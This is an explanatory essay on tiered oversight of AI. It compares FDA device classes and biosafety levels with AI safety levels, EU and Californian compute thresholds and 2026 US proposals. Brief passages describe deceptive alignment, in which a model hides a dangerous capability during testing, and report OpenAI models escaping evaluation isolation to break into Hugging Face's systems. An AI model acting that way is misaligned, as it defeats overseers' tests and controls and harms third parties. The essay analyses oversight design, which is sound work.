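# Tiered oversight of AI systems, with lessons from medical device classes and biosafety levels

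## How medical device classes, biosafety levels and AI tiers work

Under tiered oversight, a regulator, company or committee sorts things that differ widely in how dangerous they are into a few categories, called tiers, and everything in a tier gets the same minimum safeguards and scrutiny. The test or value that separates one tier from the next is called a boundary. US law has sorted medical devices this way since 1976, and the national manual for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes, which uses numbered biosafety levels, first appeared in 1984. Tiers for AI systems are much newer. Some openly copy the older schemes, and others are only proposals. *Food and Drug Regulation* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), records that one commenter proposed a risk classification like the one for medical devices when the agency asked how to hold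 AI developers to account.

In this field, a hazard is anything that can cause harm, however unlikely that harm is, while risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. A flask of live virus is the same hazard in a locked freezer as on an open bench, but the risk is far greater on the bench. A safeguard is a measure that makes harm less likely or less severe, such as an air filter, a warning label or a limit on who may use a product. Oversight intensity is how much testing, outside review, restriction and monitoring a product or system receives. Tiers are meant to make oversight intensity rise with risk without negotiating each case separately.

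### Medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has sorted about 1,700 generic types of medical device into Class I, Class II or Class III, according to the agency's *Classify Your Medical Device*. The maker of a new blood pressure monitor looks up the matching type in a public database, which determines the monitor's class and usually the paperwork, instead of arguing its risk from first principles.

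Class I devices are subject only to general controls, which apply to every device unless a regulation exempts it. According to FDA's *Regulatory Controls*, makers must register their premises, list their products, follow good manufacturing practice, keep records and report adverse events. The law also provides for mandatory recalls and bans. An elastic bandage is a Class I device. According to FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device*, it needs no FDA review before sale as long as it stays within the limits of its exemption.

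Class II adds special controls, which the FDA usually writes for one type of device at a time. These can include performance standards, a patient registry, specific labelling, test data before sale or surveillance afterwards. Market Realist's *How Does the FDA Classify Medical Devices?* (2015) lists powered wheelchairs and infusion pumps as Class II devices.

Class III devices require premarket approval in addition to the general controls. To get approval, the maker must give the FDA valid scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective for its intended use, which is the purpose the maker declares. Pacemakers are a standard example. Synectic's *How the FDA Classifies Medical Devices* puts Class III at around ten percent of devices on the market.

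By law, a device's class depends on which controls would give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective, not on the severity of the possible harm alone. A device belongs in Class II when general controls alone would not give that assurance and the FDA knows enough about the device to write special controls that would. Class III covers devices that support or sustain life, devices that prevent impairment of health, and devices whose potential for unreasonable injury the lesser controls cannot handle. It also covers devices about which the FDA has too little information to tell whether the lesser controls would be enough.

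Many Class I devices go to market without any submission to the FDA. Other devices have three main routes. The most common for Class II is the 510(k), named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker shows that the new product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market, by comparing their intended use, technology and, where necessary, test performance. If the FDA agrees, it clears the device. Equivalence is a relative standard, and a cleared device can serve as the predicate for the next one, so long chains of comparison can form.

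Premarket approval, the route for Class III devices, is the most stringent submission the FDA requires. Applicants can't rely on similarity to a device already on the market, and their evidence must include studies in patients.

De Novo classification exists because the law automatically puts any type of device that was not on the market before the Medical Device Amendments of 1976 into Class III, however low its risk. Without De Novo, a simple new sensor with no predicate would face the same process as a pacemaker. Under De Novo, its maker can argue that general controls, with or without special controls, are enough. If the FDA agrees, it puts the device in Class I or II and publishes an order that creates a new device type with its own controls. According to the FDA's slides on the process, the device can then serve as a predicate. So an unfamiliar product starts in the strictest class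 without anybody having to prove it dangerous, and its maker needs evidence to move it down.

The European Union has four classes of medical device, I, IIa, IIb and III. Makers classify their devices using general rules based on factors such as how far a device enters the body and how long it stays there. For any device above Class I, and for some in Class I, the maker then needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent assessment organisation designated by a member state. In the US, the maker would deal with the FDA itself.

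### Microbes and laboratory work

US biosafety rates microbes by risk group and laboratory work by biosafety level. Both scales run from one to four, and newcomers often mix them up.

The first rating comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose guidelines for research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material sort agents by their effect on healthy adults (NIH, 2024). Risk Group 1 agents are not associated with disease. Risk Group 2 agents cause disease that is rarely serious and that doctors can often prevent or treat. Risk Group 3 agents cause serious or lethal disease for which a vaccine or treatment may exist, and Risk Group 4 agents cause serious or lethal disease for which there is usually neither. These definitions leave out people who are more vulnerable than average, such as those who are pregnant or immunocompromised. They also depend partly on the state of medicine,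 so a new vaccine or treatment can move a microbe to a different group.

Biosafety levels are minimum sets of precautions, each building on the level below, according to *Biosafety Level Requirements* from ASPR, the preparedness agency of the US health department. They cover work practices, safety equipment and building features. At BSL-1, staff in lab coats and gloves can work at an open bench, and the room needs little more than a sink, a door and easy-to-clean surfaces. At BSL-2, the laboratory restricts access during work, and staff do anything that might splash or spray inside a biological safety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure that protects the person using it. The laboratory must also have a way to decontaminate its waste.

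BSL-3 covers potentially lethal agents that can spread through the air. The building must provide part of the protection, so a laboratory cannot reach this level by improving its practices alone. People enter through two interlocking, self-closing doors, air flows inward from the clean areas and does not recirculate, and all work with the agent takes place in a cabinet. Workers are under medical surveillance. BSL-4 covers life-threatening agents that spread through the air and have no vaccine or treatment. The laboratory occupies its own building or an isolated zone, with its own air supply and exhaust. Staff change clothes on the way in and shower on the way out, and they work either through fully enclosed cabinets or in full-body suits with a separate air supply.

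Monitoring becomes stricter as containment does. According to NIH's (2026) summary of its current rules, an institution must tell NIH immediately about any overt exposure at BSL-2, and about any overt or potential exposure at BSL-3 or BSL-4.

A risk assessment links an agent's risk group to the biosafety level for an experiment. The scientist in charge starts with the risk group, then considers how much of the agent the experiment will use, whether the procedure creates a fine spray, and whether a genetic change makes the agent more or less virulent. The resulting level may be the same as the risk group, higher or lower. An earlier edition of the national biosafety manual, in a passage reproduced on the University of Illinois website, says that risk groups "correlate with but do not equate to" biosafety levels. When researchers combine sequences from several organisms, NIH suggests considering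 the highest risk group among the sources first, and assuming that each sequence will work as it did in its original host.

SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, required different biosafety levels for different work. Early in the pandemic, NIH told institutions to treat it initially as a Risk Group 3 agent because so little was known about it. *Interim Laboratory Biosafety Guidelines for Handling and Processing Specimens* (2021), from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), allowed a hospital laboratory to process patient samples, run automated analysers and test extracted genetic material at BSL-2, but required BSL-3 for growing the virus in cell culture. A culture produces more live virus, whereas a swab holds only what the patient shed, and many of the later steps in a diagnostic test use material that is no longer infectious. Some tasks fell in between. Laboratories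 could concentrate virus from sewage in a BSL-2 room if it had one-way airflow and the staff took BSL-3 precautions, including wearing respirators.

That contrast no longer applies. NIH's *Biosafety Considerations for Research Involving SARS-CoV-2* recounts that the agencies withdrew the stricter advice after an interagency group reviewed the evidence on the virus, population immunity, and the available vaccines and treatments. NIH's starting point is now Risk Group 2. CDC's *Laboratory Biosafety Guidelines for working with SARS-CoV-2* (2024) recommends BSL-2 as the minimum for both diagnostic work and growing the virus.

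Universities can set requirements above the minimum, and they have made different choices for the same virus in the same risk group. UCLA requires "BSL-2+", an unofficial level that adds practices to BSL-2, for laboratory experiments with the virus. For animal studies, it requires ABSL-2, the animal counterpart of BSL-2. The medical school of Mount Sinai in New York kept its animal studies at ABSL-3 (ISMMS, 2025).

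The institutional biosafety committee makes these local decisions. NIH requires it to have at least five members, including at least two who have no other tie to the institution and who represent the surrounding community. Members may not take part in approving projects they work on or have a direct financial interest in. The committee assesses the containment level independently of the scientist and checks the facilities, the procedures and the training of the people involved. It reviews approved research periodically, adopts emergency plans for spills, and reports significant accidents and violations to NIH within 30 days. An institution that works at BSL-3 or BSL-4 must also appoint a biological safety officer, who carries out inspections and sits on the committee. If the guidelines do not explicitly cover an experiment, the committee may not let it begin until NIH has set the containment.

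Biosafety levels have less legal force than their detail suggests. CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL)* (2020), which defines the levels, describes itself as advisory. The NIH guidelines bind institutions as a condition of funding, and the main sanction is loss of that funding. A private laboratory that takes no NIH money can choose whether to follow them. The guidelines cover work with engineered genetic material, so ordinary research on a natural pathogen can fall outside them.

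NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) sets out a draft policy, open for comment until October 19, 2026, that would extend committee review to biohazards in general, including natural pathogens and toxins. It would also let a single committee member or a small group approve some kinds of lower-risk work. The agency also asked whether risk groups are still useful as the baseline once researchers start modifying an agent, or whether biosafety levels would serve better, so what to classify is still an open question after nearly fifty years of guidelines.

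### AI systems

Describing AI schemes requires two more terms, capability and autonomy. Capability is what a system can do when someone competently tries to get it to perform a task. This may be much more than it does in ordinary use. For example, a chatbot that refuses to write attack software may still be able to write it. Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person approving each step. A model that drafts an email for someone to check and one that sends the email itself may have the same capability but differ in autonomy.

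The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems mainly by use. The top tier is a short list of banned practices, such as social scoring. The high-risk tier includes AI in products that already need outside assessment under EU law, such as some medical devices, and AI for listed purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document the system, keep logs, make human oversight possible and complete a conformity assessment, which they carry out themselves for many of the listed purposes. A lighter tier requires that people be told when they are dealing with a chatbot or looking at synthetic media. Most other systems face few or no duties. General-purpose models, the kind that chatbots run on, have separate tiers. Their providers must document them, and providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, report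 serious incidents and secure them against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in September 2023 and modelled them loosely on biosafety levels. Anthropic (2026) describes the principle as a series of if-then commitments. If a model passes a certain capability level, such as knowing enough biology to help someone make a weapon, the company should adopt stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. ASL-1 was for systems with no meaningful potential for catastrophe, such as a chess program, ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time, and ASL-3 was stricter. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. The capability level corresponds roughly to the risk group, and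 the safeguards to the biosafety level. However, a biosafety level applies to one piece of work, while an ASL applies to a model that millions of people may use for different things. Anthropic first activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, notably classifiers that screen users' prompts and the model's answers for content related to chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry, part of a wider move from fixed lists of safeguards towards arguments that a system is safe.

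Other developers then published similar policies, called frontier safety frameworks, which link dangerous capabilities to safeguards. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and credits its own policy with encouraging them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. It also reports that several companies released models that year with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. As with a new device type at the FDA, doubt was enough to trigger stricter treatment. Most of these commitments are voluntary, but California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have begun to require frameworks from the developers of the most capable models, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose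 models encourages them too. These rules chiefly require developers to have a framework and make it public, and developers still set most of the boundaries themselves.

The schemes differ most in what they classify and who classifies it. The FDA is separate from the companies whose products it classifies. A biosafety committee belongs to the institution it oversees, but it has outside members and answers to a funder. Under a frontier safety framework, the company that built the model usually tests it, places it in a tier and decides what the tier requires.

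| Scheme | What it classifies | Who classifies | What a higher tier brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device classes | Generic types of device, according to the controls they need | The FDA | Special controls, then premarket approval |
| EU device classes | Devices, under general rules on features such as invasiveness and length of use | The maker, with a notified body checking most classes | More outside assessment of the design and the evidence |
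| Risk groups | Microbes, by their effect on healthy adults and the treatments available | NIH, in a published list | A higher starting point for containment |
| Biosafety levels | A particular piece of laboratory work | The scientist, biosafety staff and the institution's committee | Stricter practices, more equipment, a more protective building |
| EU AI Act | Uses of AI systems and, separately, general-purpose models | Mostly the provider, within categories that the law sets | For uses: transparency, then high-risk duties, then a ban. For models: evaluation, incident reporting and security |
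| AI Safety Levels (2023) | Models, by dangerous capability | Anthropic | Stronger safeguards against misuse and theft |
| Other frontier safety frameworks | Models, by dangerous capability | The developer | Additional safeguards, which each developer defines |

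## Deciding whether tiers suit AI

A government that wants to oversee AI has four broad options. It can apply the same rules to every system, approve or refuse each system individually, let companies release what they like and make them pay for any harm, or sort systems into tiers. It can also combine these options. The FDA, for example, sorts medical devices into classes and then examines each Class III device on its own evidence.

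A single set of rules for all AI systems is simple to write and avoids disputes about classification. But it has to cover both a spelling checker and a model that could help someone build a weapon, so it will be too strict for the first or too lax for the second. Case-by-case approval avoids that problem but takes a lot of expert time. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal leans towards this option. The Department of Energy would test advanced systems, give developers formal risk reports and use the results to inform licensing procedures, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

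Liability costs a government little in advance and gives companies a reason to act on what they know about their own products. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* covers a House Democrat's October 2026 draft that would make it easier for people to sue developers over harm from AI. A lawsuit needs a victim who can trace the harm to a developer, and a developer with enough money to pay. Both may exist when a chatbot gives one person bad medical advice, but after a pandemic, victims may be unable to trace the harm and the developer may be unable to pay for it. In the worst cases, liability therefore works better as a supplement to advance checks than as a substitute for them.

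### What tiers gain, and what a mistake costs

Suppose a regulator has 10,000 reviewer hours for 1,000 systems, of which 20 are dangerous. If it reviews every system equally, each gets 10 hours. If it can identify the 20 dangerous ones, it can spend 400 hours on each, forty times as much, and still have about 2 hours for each of the rest.

However, a dangerous system that lands in the low tier gets 2 hours of review instead of 10, less than it would get under equal review. Whether tiers are worthwhile depends on how often dangerous systems land there and how hard the dangers are to find. The table assumes that each hour of review has a fixed, independent chance of exposing a system's danger, 10 percent in the first case and 1 percent in the second.

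| How the regulator spends its hours | Dangerous systems found, at 10% per hour | Dangerous systems found, at 1% per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Equal review | 13 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Tiers, with all 20 in the high tier | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Tiers, with 5 of the 20 in the low tier | 16 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Tiers, with 10 of the 20 in the low tier | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

Equal review works better than tiers if dangers are easy to find and the regulator misplaces nine or more of the 20. When dangers are hard to find, 10 hours of review achieves very little, and tiers work better even if the regulator misplaces 18.

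The regulator can also reduce the harm from misclassification by raising the minimum review time. If every low-tier system gets 5 hours, each high-tier system still gets 255. With a 10 percent chance of detection per hour, reviewers then find about 14 of the 20 even when half of the 20 are in the wrong tier, slightly more than they would find with equal review.

Mistakes in the other direction take fewer review hours away from dangerous systems. If the regulator puts 60 harmless systems in the high tier along with the 20 dangerous ones, each gets 100 hours, still ten times the equal share. The makers of those 60 systems bear the delay and expense. For reviewers, though, the arithmetic favours precautionary classification, which means placing a system in the higher tier when nobody can confidently justify the lower one.

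The example favors tiers in one respect, because it treats systems placed in the wrong tier as typical. The dangers of those systems are probably the hardest to see, so 2 hours is least likely to be enough for them.

### How AI differs from devices and microbes

A medical device's class depends largely on its intended use, but a general-purpose AI model has more than one. The same model can tutor a child and search software for flaws. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay on the website of the AI teaching group fast.ai, argues that nobody who hands over a general-purpose computer can be certain that the recipient won't do harm with it. A tiered scheme therefore can't promise harmlessness or sort models only by their declared purpose, but it doesn't need to do either. An article in Lawfare recommends separate rules for developing, deploying and using AI, as in aviation,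 where the regulator approves the aircraft and other rules cover pilots, maintenance and passengers. A model could have one tier for its capabilities, and each product that uses it could have its own. The EU AI Act already has separate tiers for models and uses.

Rapid change makes AI different from medical devices and pathogens only in degree. Agencies can also revise ratings under the older schemes, as NIH did for SARS-CoV-2. AI ratings need revising more often because a developer can extend a model's abilities after release by training it further or connecting it to new tools. Regular reviews, and a list of changes that trigger an extra review, would solve most of this problem at some expense.

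Tests that lag behind the models are a harder problem. In comments on a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the framework relies on several things that do not exist yet, including methods for evaluating severe risks, metrics for loss of control and for AI that improves itself, and a supply of certified assessors. The institute expects these to take several years to build. Until then, a regulator can separate a chess program from a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) but will struggle to separate one frontier model from another.

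Unlike a faulty pacemaker, a model's weights can't be recalled after thousands of people have downloaded them. Microbes are a closer comparison because they copy themselves, and laboratories set up containment before work starts. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* makes a similar case for AI. A developer may build a dangerous model by accident, or on purpose for safety research, and decide not to release it, but someone could still steal it. Tiers for AI therefore have to apply during development as well as at release, and the higher ones need strong protection against theft. Once a model's weights are public, a regulator can move it to a higher tier but can't get the copies back.

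Most patients want their devices to work, and most laboratory staff want to avoid infection. Some AI users, by contrast, are trying to defeat the safeguards, and they can try prompt after prompt until one works. The regulator won't learn much about that danger from tests with cooperative users, so it has to measure what a determined attacker could get out of the model and how well the safeguards hold up when skilled testers attack them. Tiers can also determine who gets access. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes wider use of know-your-customer checks, like those banks run on new clients, in proportion to risk.

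Competition between developers defeats voluntary tiering, in which each company runs its own scheme. A company that places its model in a high tier pays for extra safeguards and loses time to rivals that choose a lower one. Device makers compete too, but the FDA's classes bind all of them that sell in the United States. A common scale with legal force would remedy the problem, though it would not bind AI developers abroad, and Biometric Update reports a White House warning that heavy regulation could make the United States less competitive with China. That is a reason to put few systems in the strict tiers, but it is a weaker objection to tiers than to equal rules, which would put the same burden on everyone.

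Unlike a pacemaker, an AI system might perform better because it is being inspected. The Centre for Future Generations describes "deceptive alignment", in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others, and maintains that current safety techniques can neither detect nor prevent it. If that is right, a model could hide a dangerous capability during testing and receive the 2 hours of review instead of the 400. Of the six differences, this is the most serious problem for tiers. But equal review and case-by-case approval depend on the same tests, and liability applies only after the harm. The problem is therefore a reason to distrust reassuring test results under any of the approaches, and to keep monitoring a system after assigning it to a tier. It would rule out tiers only if no evidence could ever justify a lower tier for a capable model. Every such model would then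 be in the top tier, which would amount to case-by-case approval.

Testing can also cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards in an internal cybersecurity evaluation when they got past the controls meant to isolate them. Similarly, a laboratory must handle an unfamiliar virus to learn how dangerous it is. For SARS-CoV-2, NIH started with high containment requirements and relaxed them later. An AI developer can likewise test a new model under the safeguards of a higher tier than it expects the model to need.

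### Approval before release, and its critics

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, made an early case for FDA-style review of AI in *Safe before sale* (2023). It proposed that developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products, should have to show a regulator at several approval points that their models are safe. Scrutiny would continue after release. The main attraction of this design is that the developer bears the burden of proof, so a lack of evidence would keep the product off the market, as it does with a Class III device.

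The Trump administration has rejected the comparison with the FDA. Its outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, told the Financial Times in July 2026 that "there will not be an FDA for AI," according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). He objected that companies would need "a team of lawyers" to release a model and that a central agency would put "sand in the gears" of progress.

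Krishnan's argument is against licensing every model, but the FDA does not review every device. The argument is stronger against the FDA's default of starting each new type of device in Class III, the strictest tier. If every frontier model counted as a new type, every one would start in that tier, and a slow review could last until a newer model had overtaken the one under review.

Even so, weeks before the interview, the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw the latest version of its Mythos model and paused the launch of OpenAI's 5.6. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that the White House gave a handful of technology companies an outline of a framework for reviewing frontier models before wide release, but did not publish the details. The government is controlling models case by case, using criteria that most people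 cannot see. Published tiers would at least let a developer predict how the government will treat its next model.

Other critics worry less about delay than about who benefits. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* warns that restricting frontier AI would leave it in the hands of a few companies and entrench their dominance. Some of the largest companies favour strict review. Microsoft wants the law to require government testing of the most advanced models before release, and OpenAI wants public institutions that can evaluate models before deployment. Sincere concern and commercial interest could both explain these positions, so they don't show whether the critics are right. Whatever the companies' motives, the cost of an audit is a heavier burden on a small company than on a large one.

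One reply is to put developers into tiers as well. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, has three categories of developer, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to provide transparency and incident reports. "Large" developers, with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to register, publish a safety framework and undergo an annual independent audit. "Very large" developers would have to retain a government-licensed verifier for continuous assessment, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), and penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day.

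This spares small companies much of the cost, but a small company's model could be as harmful as a large one's and would get less scrutiny. The bill also doesn't address the deeper complaint in the fast.ai essay, which is about access. If only a few companies may hold the full model, cheaper paperwork for the others makes little difference. The best protection is a narrow top tier, so that limits on access apply to few models and for specific reasons.

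### Proposals in the United States in 2026

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which appeared in November and names no author or sponsor, is the proposal closest to the older schemes. It would have federal agencies set "AI hazard levels" and the safeguards each level requires. The agencies would include the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Energy's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies. The proposal bases its scale on the Department of Energy's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and CDC's biosafety levels. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months.

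Teams of federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, as they do at large banks and nuclear power plants. They would have full access to facilities and models, but only for national security purposes, with no say over content moderation or business decisions. Under a third part of the proposal, AI for high-risk military and intelligence work would need documented risk assessments and independent testing before use. Companies that knowingly hid serious risks or recklessly ignored warning signs could face civil liability and penalties. The proposal combines tiers with continuous inspection and liability.

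Its comparison with biosafety is inexact. The CDC's manual is advisory, whereas examiners would enforce the AI levels. Biosafety precautions also depend on a risk assessment of each experiment, so the same virus can require different levels for different work. A scale that ties each hazard level to a set of safeguards would lose that flexibility unless the agencies added a similar assessment. The six-month deadline is also hard to reconcile with the Institute for Security and Technology's view that the necessary tests are years away. Six months may be enough to set a few broad levels with provisional tests, but probably not to make fine distinctions between frontier models.

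Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework on October 7. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes it as a set of principles for Congress. It has no numbered levels, but oversight would rise with risk. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), NIST would write measurable, risk-based standards for systems that could cause catastrophic harm and update them regularly. Systems that have dangerous capabilities, or that can improve themselves in ways that might bypass safety controls, would get heightened review. Developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met the standards. Open-source models would have specialised standards, which is sensible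 because nobody can recall them.

Advocacy groups have also pushed for binding rules. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations asked for mandatory government-set standards and mandatory independent audits. Senate negotiators were then drafting a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

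The draft would also override state AI laws, which supporters of federal rules disagree about. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), a libertarian Cato Institute response to Cantwell's framework, argues that a federal law is worthwhile only if it replaces state rules, because a patchwork is costly and confusing. The advocacy groups want federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls another House proposal, the Great American AI Act, the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but judges it harmful on balance as written because it would override so many state laws.

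Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, reports that in late November the White House still opposed regulating AI, although seven of the 26 founding members of the new House caucus were Republicans. State legislatures offer some evidence of what can pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which tracks state bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. If Congress follows the same pattern, the first federal tiers will probably look much like the ones developers already use.

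## Choosing what to classify and how to measure it

Developers' existing tiers classify models, but a law could instead classify finished systems, uses, activities or developers. Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model, and a software firm builds an assistant on it that helps hospitals decide which emergency patients to treat first. The law could classify the model, the assistant (a finished system), patient prioritization (a use), the training run (an activity) or the company that trained the model (a developer). A rule about the model would apply to that company before any hospital knows about the assistant, while a rule about the use would apply much later, to the software firm or the hospital.

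### Models, systems, uses, activities and developers

Intended use works well as a basis for classifying an infusion pump. The maker designs the pump for one job and writes instructions and collects evidence for that job, so the FDA knows which patients, doses and failures to ask about. A doctor may use the pump for something else, but its hardware limits the possibilities.

The developer of a general-purpose model can't give a regulator the same information about its intended use. Thousands of companies may build on the model, many of them long after its release, and a stated purpose of "general assistance" covers both a bakery's website and a power station's control room. Declaring an intended use also offers no protection against deliberate misuse, because someone planning to attack a hospital's computers won't disclose it.

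Declared use is more informative for a finished product. The seller of a hiring tool knows what the tool is for, and the main harm, unfair rejection, comes from that use. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose a sensible limit on declared use, which could raise a system's tier but not lower it. A product sold for education would still go in a high tier if its capability warranted one.

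Biosafety avoids much of the difficulty by rating the microbe and the work separately. Microbes are rated nationally, so individual laboratories don't have to repeat the research. Rating the work locally means that simple tasks don't require the precautions that riskier ones need.

AI needs two ratings for similar reasons. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) argues that the risk depends not only on what the AI can do but also on the users' expertise and intent, their access to laboratory tools and the safeguards in place. Software that lets a model plan, call other programs and act on the results can also make a system more capable than the model alone. In three laboratory experiments described in the paper, scripts generated by OpenAI's o4-mini-high directed a liquid-handling robot to assemble DNA with the expected sequences. Someone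 who rated only the model could easily overlook what it can do when connected to a robot.

A biosafety committee can review every project, but a popular chatbot receives too many requests for anyone to review each one. The practical counterpart of a laboratory project is a deployment, meaning a model together with its tools, its safeguards and the people who can use it. How freely the system acts also matters and needs a separate scale.

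Classifying activities would cover work done before a model is finished. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want to slow AI progress by limiting the compute (computing work) that companies spend on improving AI. They say a usable definition must meet three conditions: restricting the listed activities must substantially slow progress, the restriction must still do so if companies relabel their work, and reasonable experts must largely agree on how to classify each case. Counting all work by AI companies would meet these conditions, but Westover and Sheffield want to leave room for safety research and outside access to models. Any narrower definition requires someone to see how a company uses its computers, so it suits a scheme with on-site inspectors better than one that relies on published reports.

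Classifying developers is right for duties that a company has whatever it is training, such as protecting whistleblowers and securing its offices. But it is a poor way to judge how dangerous a system is, because one company may offer both a frontier model and a spam filter.

### Five measures compared

After choosing what to classify, a regulator must choose what to measure. The main measures differ in cost, how easily an outsider can check them, and how early they are available.

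| Measure | Cost | Ease of checking | When available | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Very low | Easy with the developer's records, hard without them | Before training | Misses efficient or specialised models and catches wasteful ones |
| Tested capability | High, especially for trials with people | Hard, because it takes skilled testers with access to the model | During or after training | Misses abilities that the testers fail to bring out |
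| Declared use | Low | Easy to read, hard to verify | Before sale | Misses misuse and unplanned uses |
| Number of users | Low | Easy for hosted models, very hard for downloaded ones | After release | Misses dangerous models with few users |
| Developer size | Low | Easy, from company accounts | Before training | Misses dangerous models from small companies |

The number of users is most useful as a measure when harm grows with each user, as with bad medical advice. It is almost useless for a model that could help build a weapon, because one user may be enough to cause the harm. Developer size is worth knowing because it shows who can afford an audit, but it doesn't show who needs one.

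Training compute appeals to legislators because it is easy to measure, can be known before a model exists, and relates to the model itself. Developer size has only the first two of these advantages.

### Compute boundaries in European and Californian law

Under Articles 51 and 52 of the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that the model will reach it. The provider can then argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties on evaluation, incident reporting and security apply.

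The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, using criteria that include benchmark results and the number of users. For example, the Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission can amend the threshold through secondary legislation.

California's SB 53 sets a higher compute threshold and adds a test of company size. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A "large frontier developer" is a developer of such models that had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers that meet both tests. A smaller developer above the compute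 threshold must still publish a transparency report for each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state.

SB 53 has no procedure for developers to argue that a model trained with more than 10^26 operations is harmless, and it does not let the state designate a dangerous model below that threshold. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed the bill to address opposition by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million, excluding models below the compute threshold and removing the Attorney General's power to adjust definitions by regulation. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore be presumed to pose systemic risk in Europe but fall outside California's definition. SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), so the choice of threshold matters there too.

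### Frontier models below 10^26

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it called the threshold of 10^26 operations an "acceptable starting point" but warned that it might miss some powerful models. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that set new performance records, had used fewer operations than that, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

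The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes Kaplan as adding that "in many cases they used considerably less." According to the post, Anthropic's total includes reinforcement learning, as California's does, so the two figures are comparable. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" still allows the largest Claude models to have used more. Nesov had previously guessed that one series of Claude models started at about 3 × 10^26 operations, three times California's figure, but now thinks that some of those models were below California's figure. Developers usually keep these numbers secret, so a regulator that relied on outside estimates could misjudge whether a model is above the threshold.

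Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that relying on a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone had left the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI models broke out of a test, outside regulation, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. It believes that it trains more efficiently than its rivals, so the lower threshold might affect its own models more than theirs.

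Lowering the figure tenfold would help only temporarily. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) estimates how fast better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. It combines results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score, C, and models it as C = k log F + b, where F is training compute and b reflects the quality of the algorithms. The average k across three families of Llama models was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a fixed score therefore fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

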